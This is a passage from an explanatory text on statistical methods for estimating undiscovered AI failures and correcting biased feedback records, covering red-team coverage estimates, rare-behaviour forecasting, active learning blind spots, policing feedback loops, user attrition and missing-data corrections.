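A diversity objective reduces the reward for successes that resemble earlier ones. For example, the developer could divide the reward by one plus the number of previous successes of the same kind. After one success with the better attack, its expected reward would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, so the attacker would do better to try the other kind, which has an expected reward of 0.20. This works only if the developer measures resemblance by the fault each attack exposes. If the measure is based on wording, the attacker can collect the reward by rephrasing an old attack.

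Coverage scores have a similar weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories an attacker activates, and novelty by how far the attacker's findings are from known examples. These measures can distinguish a varied set of findings from many versions of one. But an attacker could activate all six categories using only English, so a higher coverage score wouldn't show that it had searched any other language.

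### Estimating what testers haven't found

A developer can estimate how much a red team is still missing by counting the types of failure it has found only once. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of further findings that will be of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all findings so far

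If 60 of a red team's 400 successful findings are each the only one of its type, about 15% (60 ÷ 400) of further findings should be of a new type.

This works because any of the 400 findings could have arrived last. The last finding would have been a new type only if none of the other 399 shared its type, which is true of 60 of the 400. The same reasoning applies almost exactly to the next finding, so it has about a 15% chance of being a new type.

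The estimate doesn't give the number of undiscovered types. A type that accounted for 1% of findings would have had a 98% chance of appearing at least once among the 400, so the missing 15% probably consists of many rarer types. The 15% applies only to successful attempts, so if only 4% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is 4% × 15%, or 0.6%.

It also has a wide margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit that holds with probability of at least 1 − γ, whatever the mix of types:

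error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / N )

With N = 400 findings and 95% confidence, the limit on the error is about 26 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 41%. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of five points this way would take more than 10,000 findings.

The more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes independent findings from one unchanging source. If a worker paid by the conversation adds 200 repeats of a failure the team already knows, the estimate falls from 15% (60 ÷ 400) to 10% (60 ÷ 600). The search then looks more complete, although the team has learned nothing new about the model. The lower figure may correctly predict what the same team will submit next if that worker continues, but it doesn't reliably predict what a different team would find.

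The estimate provides no information about a language that nobody tested. Suppose all 400 findings are in English and are a fair sample of the failures English speakers encounter, 15% of which are estimated to be of new types. Suppose also that a fifth of the assistant's failures in real use happen in Tamil, and the rest in English. If none of the Tamil failures are of a new type, new types make up 0.8 × 15% = 12% of all failures. If all of them are, the share is 12% + 20% = 32%. The English findings fit both cases equally well, and another 4,000 of them would not show which is correct. Likewise, a Good–Turing estimate from the attacks written by Anthropic's 2022 testers would have revealed little about harmful code, however many more they had written in the same way.

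A developer can get a more useful estimate by testing a random sample of the tasks that users are expected to bring. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. The definition of "unlike" is flexible, so a developer could count a failure as new if none of its existing fixes would prevent it.

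Ordinary Good–Turing limits don't account for repeated checking. A developer who recalculates the limit after every test, and releases the model as soon as the figure looks low enough, may have stopped when the figure was low by chance. Li and colleagues construct a limit that holds at every point in testing at once, with a chosen level of confidence, so the developer can check it as often as they like. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

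Li and colleagues extend the method to cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way. That could help if the tests included too few Tamil sessions, but not if they included none, because there would be nothing to reweight. The same lack of overlap affects ratings and logs.

### Forecasting a known but rare failure

When a developer tests a model for a specific behaviour it fears, a clean result offers limited reassurance about whether that behaviour will occur once millions of people use the model. If 1,000 random queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures per million queries.

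*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by estimating each query's chance of producing the behaviour, even when that chance is tiny. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a request once and comply when it gets the same request again. The paper also studies how the highest chance grows as the number of queries increases.

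Let pₙ be the failure probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, −ln(pₙ) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger n. In the invented example below, the factor is three-quarters.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | Source |
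|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That's imprecise, but enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand one. Across their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

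Forecasts can also help a developer choose between automated attackers. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap model with many attempts or an expensive one with fewer would find the riskier query. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the difference in risk was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Such forecasts help a developer find one very effective attack, but not necessarily a wider range of failures.

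The conditions were favourable because a model generated both the test queries and the simulated real ones for each substance from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real queries differ from test queries, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. The method also requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance, whereas Good–Turing estimates how often unnamed behaviours will turn up.

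Neither method can cover speakers of Tamil or Singlish until somebody runs tests in those languages. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) provides tests in both, as well as in Chinese and Malay. Those tests check for toxic content, though, so they would miss a polite answer that gave a Tamil-speaking tenant the wrong rent rule.

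## How earlier records decide what is examined next

Hu and colleagues had to choose Tamil and Singlish before anyone could run toxicity tests in them. Developers often base such choices on their existing records. They may use a model to pick which cases people label next, or send reviewers back to where they found problems before. Both methods save much work, but both can leave a subgroup unexamined because nobody has examined it so far.

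### Labelling the uncertain cases

In active learning, a model, or a rule based on it, determines which cases people label next. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual procedure. A developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled cases, asks people to label a few random ones, and fits a classifier to those labels. The classifier's scores show which remaining case it is least certain about. A person labels that case, the developer refits the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

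Researchers use the term uncertainty sampling for the rule that people check only the cases a model is uncertain about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that looks for cats in photographs. A person checks a photograph only if the model isn't certain whether it shows a cat.

Using earlier labels to choose what to label next can mean far fewer labels are needed. Suppose a developer sorts conversations by a risk score, and every conversation below some unknown cut-off is harmless while every one above it is harmful. Finding the cut-off to within one part in a million would take about a million random labels. But if a person labels the middle conversation, the developer learns which half contains the cut-off and can have the middle of that half labeled next. Repeating this takes about 20 labels, because halving a million 20 times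 leaves roughly one.

Real problems rarely have a perfect cut-off. If even the best available classifier is wrong in 10% of cases, active learning on some problems needs at least about a tenth as many labels as random sampling, ignoring constants. That's still a large saving, but far smaller than going from a million labels to 20.

### A group that nobody asks about

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how uncertainty sampling can fail even with unlimited labels. Their cases fall into four groups along a line. The classifier has to choose one cut-off and call everything to the right of it harmful. These labels reproduce their figures:

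| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Harmless |
| 2 | 5% | Harmful |
| 3 | 5% | Left half harmless, right half harmful |
| 4 | 45% | Harmful |

If people first label ten random cases, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from groups 1 and 4. The classifier then puts its cut-off about halfway between those groups, which falls inside group 3. The next case to be labelled is the least certain one, which is the one nearest the cut-off, so it comes from group 3, as does every case after that. The cut-off settles in the middle of group 3. The classifier then gets groups 1, 3 and 4 right and all of group 2 wrong, an error rate of 5%.

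A cut-off at the left edge of group 2 would misclassify only half of group 3, for an overall error rate of 2.5%. The classifier never moves its cut-off there because group 2 lies well to the left of the current one. It confidently scores those cases as harmless, so nobody labels any of them and discovers the mistake.

The first random batch offers some protection, but much less for small groups. A hundred random labels would miss a group that makes up 5% of cases 0.6% of the time, and a group that makes up 0.5% of cases 61% of the time. In the earlier example of a safety classifier that caught 30% of violations in language B, many of the missed violations might use slang that gets a very low risk score. Uncertainty sampling would then direct reviewers to borderline conversations and away from the slang.

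A more cautious rule avoids this problem by keeping every classifier that fits the labels reasonably well and requesting a label whenever any two of them disagree. After a first batch from groups 1 and 4, all the cut-offs between those groups remain plausible. They disagree about group 2, so somebody labels it. Dasgupta explains that this rule can still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. But it works only if some plausible classifier would classify the overlooked group as harmful. If every candidate wrongly treats the slang in language B as harmless, they will all agree and the rule will not request a label.

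### Random choices and importance weights

Another solution is to choose cases partly at random and correct for the selection afterwards. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) give each incoming case a probability p of receiving a label, which is higher when the plausible classifiers disagree about the case. Each labeled case is then weighted by 1/p in training.

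To apply the method to 10,000 cases from the four groups, people could label all 500 cases in group 3, where the classifier is uncertain, and a random tenth of the rest, for a total of about 1,450 labels. About 50 of these labels come from group 2, and each counts ten times. The original cut-off now has about 500 weighted errors and the better one has 250, so training picks the better one.

This is the same arithmetic as weighting users' ratings by one divided by their observation rate, but here the developer knows the rate exactly because the developer set it.

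The simplest version of the guarantee requires p to always be at least p_min, for some p_min above zero, which is the overlap condition again. The classifier then approaches the best one available as labels accumulate. But in the worst case this guarantee allows, the method could need 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, or 200 times as many if p_min is 10%. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a better guarantee for a rule that sets p by the amount of disagreement. With that rule, active learning is never much worse than ordinary learning.

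The experiments went much better than the worst case. One version learned to tell handwritten threes from fives as accurately as a classifier trained on all the labels, using less than a third of them. On five other datasets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was within one percentage point of the rate with full labelling on four datasets and three points lower on the fifth. These are overall error rates, so they don't show whether small groups did as well.

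Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, extended the correction to the more common situation in which a developer picks from a fixed pool and never picks the same case twice. If the pool has N cases, the budget is M labels, and the rule picks the mth case with probability q, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 )

Under random picking, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the budget is small compared with the pool, a case gets a weight of about a quarter if the rule was four times as likely to pick it as random sampling would have been.

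Removing the bias improved linear regression models. With few labels, the corrected model came close to the one that labelling all the data would have produced. But in neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified small images, the correction made results slightly worse in most tests and changed little in another.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two opposite biases in the training error. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, which makes the training error too low. Active learning picks hard cases, which makes it too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only the second leaves the full effect of the first. Linear regression can't overfit much, so its first bias was small.

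Reward models are also large neural networks, so the correction may do little for their training. The researchers do recommend using the weights to measure a finished model if the test cases played no part in training, because there is then no overfitting to offset. They also expect the correction to matter more when some categories are rare. They judged their networks on whole test sets, so a correction that slightly lowered overall accuracy could still have helped a small group.

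Many researchers have ignored the problem. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that built on one influential method of active learning for images. Two mentioned the bias, and none corrected it.

A developer can add randomness to almost any selection rule by choosing, say, 5% of cases at random and using the rule to choose the rest. This prevents permanent blind spots but finds small groups slowly. Of 10,000 labeled cases, 500 would be chosen at random, and about five of those would come from a group that makes up 1% of all cases.

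### Choosing comparisons for language models

Active learning suits preference data because human comparisons are expensive and many of them teach a reward model little. Liu and colleagues show how much a comparison adds under the Bradley-Terry formula. For a single feature,

information = p(1 − p) × (difference between the two answers on that feature)²

where p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer. At p = 50%, the first factor is 0.25. At 99% it is 0.01, so the comparison is worth about a twenty-fifth as much, provided the prediction is right. A reward model that wrongly gives a confident legal answer a 99% chance of beating a hesitant one would make that comparison look like a waste of money.

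Some rules choose a batch of comparisons that together provide as much information as possible about all the weights in the reward model. A common measure, D-optimality, multiplies together the information about each independent feature. Suppose one feature measures brevity in answers about cooking and another measures brevity in answers about tenancy, and the developer has 10,000 comparisons on the first and ten on the second. One more comparison about tenancy raises the product by 10%, while one more about cooking raises it by 0.01%, so the rule would favour tenancy.

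That works only if the features separate the two subjects. If the model represents all short answers the same way, the rule treats a tenancy comparison as the 10,011th comparison about brevity. The rule also can't choose tenancy questions if none are in the pool, perhaps because they all came through a letting agency with zero data retention.

Other rules choose comparisons one at a time by the model's current uncertainty. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) and Das and colleagues (2026) among the examples, and list several possible measures:

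- *Predictive entropy* is highest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. That can happen because the model has seen few similar comparisons, or because people really are evenly divided. The rule could keep buying labels on a subject that splits users in half, although more labels would never settle it.
- *Posterior variance* measures how uncertain the difference between the two scores is. It falls as comparisons accumulate even if people remain divided, so it directs effort to subjects with few records.
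- *Expected information gain* estimates how much a new label would reduce the model's uncertainty.

Variance looks like a better guide than entropy for subgroups with little feedback, provided the model's measured uncertainty is high where records are missing.

Some methods also choose the rater. They give each rater a number, β, for how closely that person's choices follow the shared reward:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( β × (r(A) − r(B)) )

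The model treats a rater with a β near zero as choosing almost at random, so asking that person adds little information. But someone with different needs can also get a β near zero. If most people prefer short answers and a group of tenants prefers them half the time, the model will estimate a β of zero from the tenants' choices on those pairs. A method that favours reliable raters would then stop asking the tenants, even though it hasn't learned their preferences.

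Many such methods also assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject. A 2026 framework described by Liu and colleagues uses D-optimality to choose the conversation and the rater together, and allows a rater's reliability to vary by context. For example, it could send rent questions to a housing lawyer without treating the lawyer as an expert on recipes.

The survey discusses these methods mainly as ways to estimate the reward model accurately with a limited budget. It gives no figures for labels saved or for separate groups of users, so the subgroup effects described here follow from the rules, not from experiments.

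### Searching for confident mistakes

Researchers call a mistake that a model makes with high confidence an "unknown unknown". Random checking finds these mistakes slowly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, consider a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that the classifier had missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

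The researchers paid people to search the web for such pages instead. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for a page the classifier mislabeled. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

In the first design, workers had to wait for a human verdict, so they couldn't tell whether their approach was working. When a later design showed them the classifier's answer immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because those were much easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error.

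They compared the final version with a standard check, in which reviewers read equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence scores. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages reviewers checked and 27% of the pages workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The classifier had passed a quarter of the errors that workers found with 100% confidence. The workers' finds also tended to form coherent groups, which makes them more useful for repairing a classifier than isolated errors.

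As with red-team findings, these percentages don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, and the workers could find only the failures they thought to look for.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated part of the search. They imagine a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in training, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone and confidently call a white dog a cat.

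Their method first groups cases that have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then asks a person to label one case from each group. After that, it chooses the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + uncertainty bonus

where the payoff is 1 for a confident mistake and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the label. In a simple version, the bonus is √(2 ln T / n) for a group with n labels out of T in total. Suppose that after 30 labels, and ignoring their cost, one group has yielded two mistakes in ten and another none in two. The first scores 0.2 + 0.82 = 1.02 and the second 0 + 1.84 = 1.84, so the next label goes to the second group. The full method gives less weight to older results, because each mistake found leaves fewer in that group.

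This search makes a blind spot less likely to last, because it treats a lack of labels as a reason to look. It assumes that confident mistakes cluster and that the available features distinguish the cluster. A record of each animal's colour and nose shape would make white dogs easy to isolate. If the classifier's mistakes depended on something nobody had recorded, the method would do no better than guessing. Lakkaraju and colleagues search only the cases they are given, so they could not find a white dog if no photograph in the pool showed one.

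*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines both ideas. The method turns the model's confident predictions into simple rules and gives human workers one rule at a time, which focuses their imagination on one part of the model's behaviour.

### Patrols that follow their own records

What is examined next can depend on past findings even when nobody intends to use active learning. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers then discover more crime there, and the software uses those discoveries to plan the next patrols.

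One model of how crime records direct policing uses an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in neighbourhood A or B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. If the first discovery happens in A, the next visit has a two-thirds chance of going to A. If the second discovery is also in A, the chance rises to three-quarters. Over time the share of visits going to A settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Nobody can tell from the records that the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, because the number of discoveries in each depends on the number of visits.

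If one neighbourhood has more crime than another, its share of patrols grows beyond its share of the crime. In the next table, 10% of patrols in neighbourhood A and 20% of those in neighbourhood B discover a crime. Both neighbourhoods start with 50 records, and the police make 1,000 patrols a month. The figures are averages.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
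|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 40 | 120 | 66% |
| 3 | 341 | 659 | 34 | 132 | 70% |
| 4 | 302 | 698 | 30 | 140 | 73% |

Area B has two-thirds of the crime, so Ensign and colleagues would send it two-thirds of the patrols. But B's share of the records passes two-thirds in the third month, and in the long run B gets every patrol. Double counting causes this, since B gains records both because it has more crime and because it has more patrols.

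The same thing eventually happens if the crime rates are 10% and 11%, but it can take a very long time. With ten starting records each and one patrol a day, B's average share would take more than 60 years to reach about 61%. When the true difference is small, over any realistic period the starting records and early luck matter more than the runaway.

Patrols become concentrated in one area faster when the areas differ more. A simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, used estimates of drug use and gradually dropped old records. The estimates justified sending 57% of patrols to the area with more drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days that area was getting all of them.

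They correct for this by discarding some discoveries. A crime found in A is recorded with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. In the second month of the table, this keeps 60% of A's 40 discoveries (24) and 40% of B's 120 (48), a one-to-two ratio that matches the crime rates. Giving each discovery a weight that falls as patrols increase would have the same effect without discarding data. In simulations, the filtered records settled around the right shares, though noisily when the researchers applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial policing program.

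Crimes reported by residents also help, because they don't depend on where the police go. If reports and discoveries each had half the weight in the example above, B's share of patrols would settle at about 73% instead of 100%, which is still above the correct 67%.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents' reports reflect the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against the second assumption. If residents of one neighbourhood distrust the police and report less, correcting for patrols won't remove the resulting error. The correction also can't restore records from a neighbourhood that gets no patrols.

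AI companies have the components of such a loop. Reviewers at Anthropic and Google mostly read conversations that classifiers have flagged, and Anthropic uses testers' findings to shape its detection systems. Unlike a patrol, which can't be everywhere, a classifier can read every conversation, but reviewers' time and engineers' work on better classifiers are scarce. If a company assigned these by the number of confirmed violations, language A in the earlier example would get three times as much attention as language B, although both had 500 violations. That attention could then uncover more violations in A.

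These practices make the loop plausible but don't show that it exists. To test for it, a company could compare its allocation of reviewers over several years with violation rates from random samples of conversations in each language.

### Users who stop coming back

Records can also shrink because the people who would have supplied them have left. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that retrains regularly on its current users' data:

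users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

A smaller share of users stay as errors rise. Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals its error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, where departures match arrivals, and a group with a 40% error rate settles at 2,500. The group with the higher error rate ends up with a fifth of the users, so retraining on current users gives it a fifth of the weight.

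A service that starts out fair can drift the same way. Suppose half the users want short answers and half want long ones, at −1 and +1 on a scale of length, and the service gives everyone the same length. Each user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the length they want and the length they get, and the share of users who stay is e^(−dissatisfaction). The fair compromise is 0. If by chance the short-answer group makes up 52% of users, retraining moves the length to −0.04. Then 39.8% of that group stay, compared with 33.9% of the other. If equal numbers of new users from each group arrive, the short-answer group's share grows to about 52.2% by the next round, and the next retraining moves the length further toward −1.

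Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task that began with two groups of equal size, which the model classified with similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary retraining, one group contributed almost no data.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve while the smaller group gets worse service, because that group counts for less and less of the average. If 80% of users get 90% accuracy and the rest get 60%, the average is 84%. If the second group then shrinks to 5% of users and its accuracy falls to 50%, the average rises to 88%.

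The drift requires a trade-off between groups. A model with one cut-off or one answer length can't serve both, but a large assistant that adapts to each prompt often can, so improving its English need not damage its Welsh. The danger is greatest when the prompt doesn't reveal the difference between groups, or when the groups compete for a limited labelling budget.

Nam and colleagues found a somewhat more negative tone among programmers who later gave up Google's coding assistant, which fits one step of this loop. The finding doesn't show that Google retrained the assistant on the remaining users' feedback, or that the assistant then got worse for people like those who had left. A company could check for this loop by tracking each group's departures and error rates through several rounds of retraining, including errors on the questions that former users asked.

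### Directing effort to the worst-served group

A developer can instead choose cases because a group may be getting poor results. Dasgupta and Hsu propose a rule that comes close to this. They sort the unlabelled cases into clusters, label random cases within each, and split any cluster whose labels turn out to be mixed. Because the choice within a cluster is random, the method can't ignore group 2 in their example for ever. The next label goes to a cluster with a probability proportional to

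cluster's share of all cases × highest plausible error rate in that cluster

The highest plausible error rate is large when a cluster has few labels, even if none of them are errors. Five labels without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 45%. With 50 errors in 500 labels, the upper limit is about 12%.

Whether this favours small groups depends on the first factor. If the first cluster has 1% of the cases and the second has 99%, the first cluster gets about one label in 27 with the factor and nearly four in five without it. Including the factor is meant to reduce errors across all cases, while omitting it is meant to help whichever group may be worst off. Omitting it leaves fewer labels for everyone else, and any overall average must then be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

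When the method samples clusters in proportion to their size, and some division into m clusters leaves each one with nearly uniform labels, a number of labels roughly proportional to m is guaranteed to be enough to label the whole pool well. With the researchers' settings, the error is at most three times that of the best such division, plus a small margin.

Directing labels to where errors are most common can waste them, as Dasgupta and Hsu illustrate with two clusters of equal size. In one, 5% of cases have the minority label, and splitting the cluster further could remove all of those errors. In the other, the labels are evenly mixed and no amount of splitting helps. Their rule would put ten times as many labels into the second cluster. In the same way, a developer could spend its budget on a subject where users simply disagree and miss a small, fixable fault elsewhere.

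Hashimoto and colleagues change the training instead of the sampling, with a method called distributionally robust optimization. It minimises the model's error under the least favourable reweighting of the data within a set limit, and it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In practice, training ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold η and counts the others by

(loss − η)²

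With η at 0.5, a case with a loss of 0.6 counts 0.01 and one with a loss of 0.9 counts 0.16, or 16 times as much. A badly served group has many high losses, so training concentrates on it.

The developer has to choose α, the share of the data held by the smallest group to protect. The method then gives an upper limit on the average loss of every group at least that large. Protecting smaller groups requires much more extreme reweighting, and the limit on reweighting grows with (1/α − 1)². This term is 16 for a group with 20% of the data and 361 for one with 5%, so the guarantee can become too loose to be useful. If a group has almost disappeared from the data, no training method can protect it.

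In the simulated task where ordinary retraining lost one group, the robust method kept accuracy for that group at about 80%. The researchers also tried the method on an autocomplete tool. They trained simple language models on varying mixes of tweets that another study had classified as African-American or Standard American English. They asked 1,000 people to copy tweets of one type with the tool's help, rate the experience and say whether they would keep using the tool.

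The researchers fed these answers into their model of departures. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. If those rates held and arrivals didn't change, the group would settle at twice the size it would reach with 70% staying. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell slightly.

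This evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants copied tweets the researchers assigned to them, and people who say they will keep using a tool may not do so. The researchers simulated the changes over time because the full experiment would have cost too much.

Hashimoto and colleagues base their goal on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off group. They acknowledge the criticism that this principle is too risk-averse, since it can accept large losses for most people to secure a small gain for a few. They also advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

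A more immediate problem for AI assistants is that a high loss doesn't prove that a user is badly served. The user may have clicked the wrong button or may be trying to manipulate the model. A reward model that correctly scores refusals highly would have a high loss on feedback from users who want help with a jailbreak. Training that concentrates on high losses would push the model to satisfy those users, as if they were a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can protect unknown groups and also resist this kind of attack.

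## Correcting the records and collecting better ones

A developer who knows how often each kind of case is recorded can tell which users are underrepresented without guessing from high losses. Statisticians have used observation rates to correct incomplete data for decades, and in 2026 researchers began building the same ideas into reward models. Every such correction depends on an assumption about why cases are missing. Developers can make some of those assumptions true by changing how they collect records.

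### Weighting by the observation rate

Let π(X) be the chance that a case with known traits X leaves a record. Inverse weighting divides each recorded outcome by that chance, counts unrecorded cases as zero, and averages over all N cases:

estimate = (1/N) × sum of R × Y / π(X)

This works because, if the data are missing at random, R and Y are unrelated among cases with the same X. The average of R × Y among those cases is therefore π(X) times the average of Y. Dividing by π(X) leaves the average of Y, and averaging over X gives the average for the whole population. The division also requires overlap, meaning that π(X) is above zero for every X in the population.

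Training can use the same weights, as importance-weighted active learning does.

The trouble with small rates is that a few records end up carrying most of the weight. A standard measure of the damage is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the earlier example with two groups of users, the 36,500 weighted ratings are as informative as about 23,500 equally weighted ones, which is a tolerable loss. If group B left only five ratings, each with a weight of 20,000, the whole set would be as informative as about 490 equally weighted ratings.

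Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that the variance of such estimates grows roughly in proportion to 1/η, where η is the smallest rate. They study medical testing, where tiny rates are common because doctors follow sharp rules, testing only patients whose symptoms justify it. A company that stores only the conversations its classifier flags follows the same kind of rule.

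One partial remedy is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. If eight B users rated instead of five, and all eight were satisfied, plain weighting would count 160,000 satisfied conversations in a group that had only 100,000. Self-normalisation prevents such impossible figures but introduces a small bias. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, found that it gave steadier estimates than plain weighting in simulated data. They also penalised very large weights during training. Both steps steady the estimate, but neither adds information about group B.

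### Two chances to be right

A developer can also predict the missing outcomes. Let m(X) be a model's prediction of the average outcome for cases with traits X, and let p(X) be the developer's estimate of the true observation rate π(X). A doubly robust estimate starts with the prediction for every case and uses the recorded cases to correct it:

estimate = average of [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / p(X) ]

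If the data are missing at random, the remaining error is, on average,

error = average of [ (π(X)/p(X) − 1) × (true average outcome − m(X)) ]

Because the error is a product, it is zero if either the rates or the predictions are right, and small if both are roughly right. Suppose group B's true satisfaction is 50% but the model predicts 60%, and B's true observation rate is 0.5% but the developer believes it is 0.6%. The prediction alone would be 10 points too high, and plain weighting would give 41.7%, about 8 points too low. The doubly robust estimate is 51.7%, less than 2 points too high.

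Liu and colleagues use a weighted estimator from this family in their study of bail and credit algorithms when they assume that outcomes are missing at random and that overlap holds. Xu, Ye and colleagues apply the idea to preference training in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Given enough data, their algorithm finds the right answer if either the model of people's preferences or the reference policy (the model that training starts from) is correctly specified. That protects against a mistaken Bradley-Terry formula, for example, but neither component describes which users chose to give feedback.

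The method is less reliable than its name implies when recording depends on the outcome. In the version of the example where satisfied B users rate nine times as often as dissatisfied ones, a model trained on the ratings predicts 90% satisfaction. The ratings meant to correct it also average 90%, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays 40 points too high.

### When the outcome decides what gets recorded

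The economist James Heckman proposed a way out in 1979, which was to model the outcome and the decision to respond together. One equation predicts each user's satisfaction and another predicts their inclination to respond, and a user responds if that inclination passes a threshold. Each equation has an error term for everything it leaves out. Heckman assumed that the two errors follow a joint normal distribution with some correlation ρ. It follows that

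recorded average = true average + ρ × σ × λ

where σ is the standard deviation of the satisfaction error. Among users with the same known traits, λ depends only on the share who respond. It is about 2.42 when 2% respond, 1.40 when 20% do, and zero when everyone does.

Suppose a company shows a reminder to a random half of its users. Without the reminder, 2% respond and their average rating is 3.74 out of 5. With it, 20% respond and the average is 3.64. The drop of 0.10 equals ρσ × (2.42 − 1.40), so ρσ is about 0.1, and the true average is 3.74 − 0.1 × 2.42, or about 3.50.

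This method needs something that changes who responds without changing how satisfied they are, and a random reminder is close to ideal. It also assumes a normal distribution, which is harder to defend. The data show how the average changes as the response rate rises from 2% to 20%, but the extrapolation to 100% depends on the assumed bell curve. If the 80% who don't respond differ from what the curve implies, the estimate will be wrong, and the recorded ratings may not show it. Chen and colleagues give this risk of a wrong model as one reason to look for a different method.

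Their alternative is a *shadow variable*, which must be available for every case. Unlike a reminder, it is related to the outcome, and once the outcome and the other known traits are fixed, it has no connection with whether the case is recorded. They use a language model's assessment of each customer-service transcript, such as whether the request was resolved.

Group B shows how this can help. Suppose a language model judges that the request was resolved in 360 of the 450 conversations with positive ratings (80%) and 15 of the 50 with negative ones (30%). If the judgement is a valid shadow variable, these percentages also hold for satisfied and dissatisfied users who never rated. The language model then reads all 100,000 conversations and finds 55% resolved. If s is the share of satisfied users,

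0.80 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.55

so s is 50%, the true figure, even though 90% of the ratings were positive. The language model was often wrong about individual users. What mattered was that it was wrong equally often about users who rated and users who didn't.

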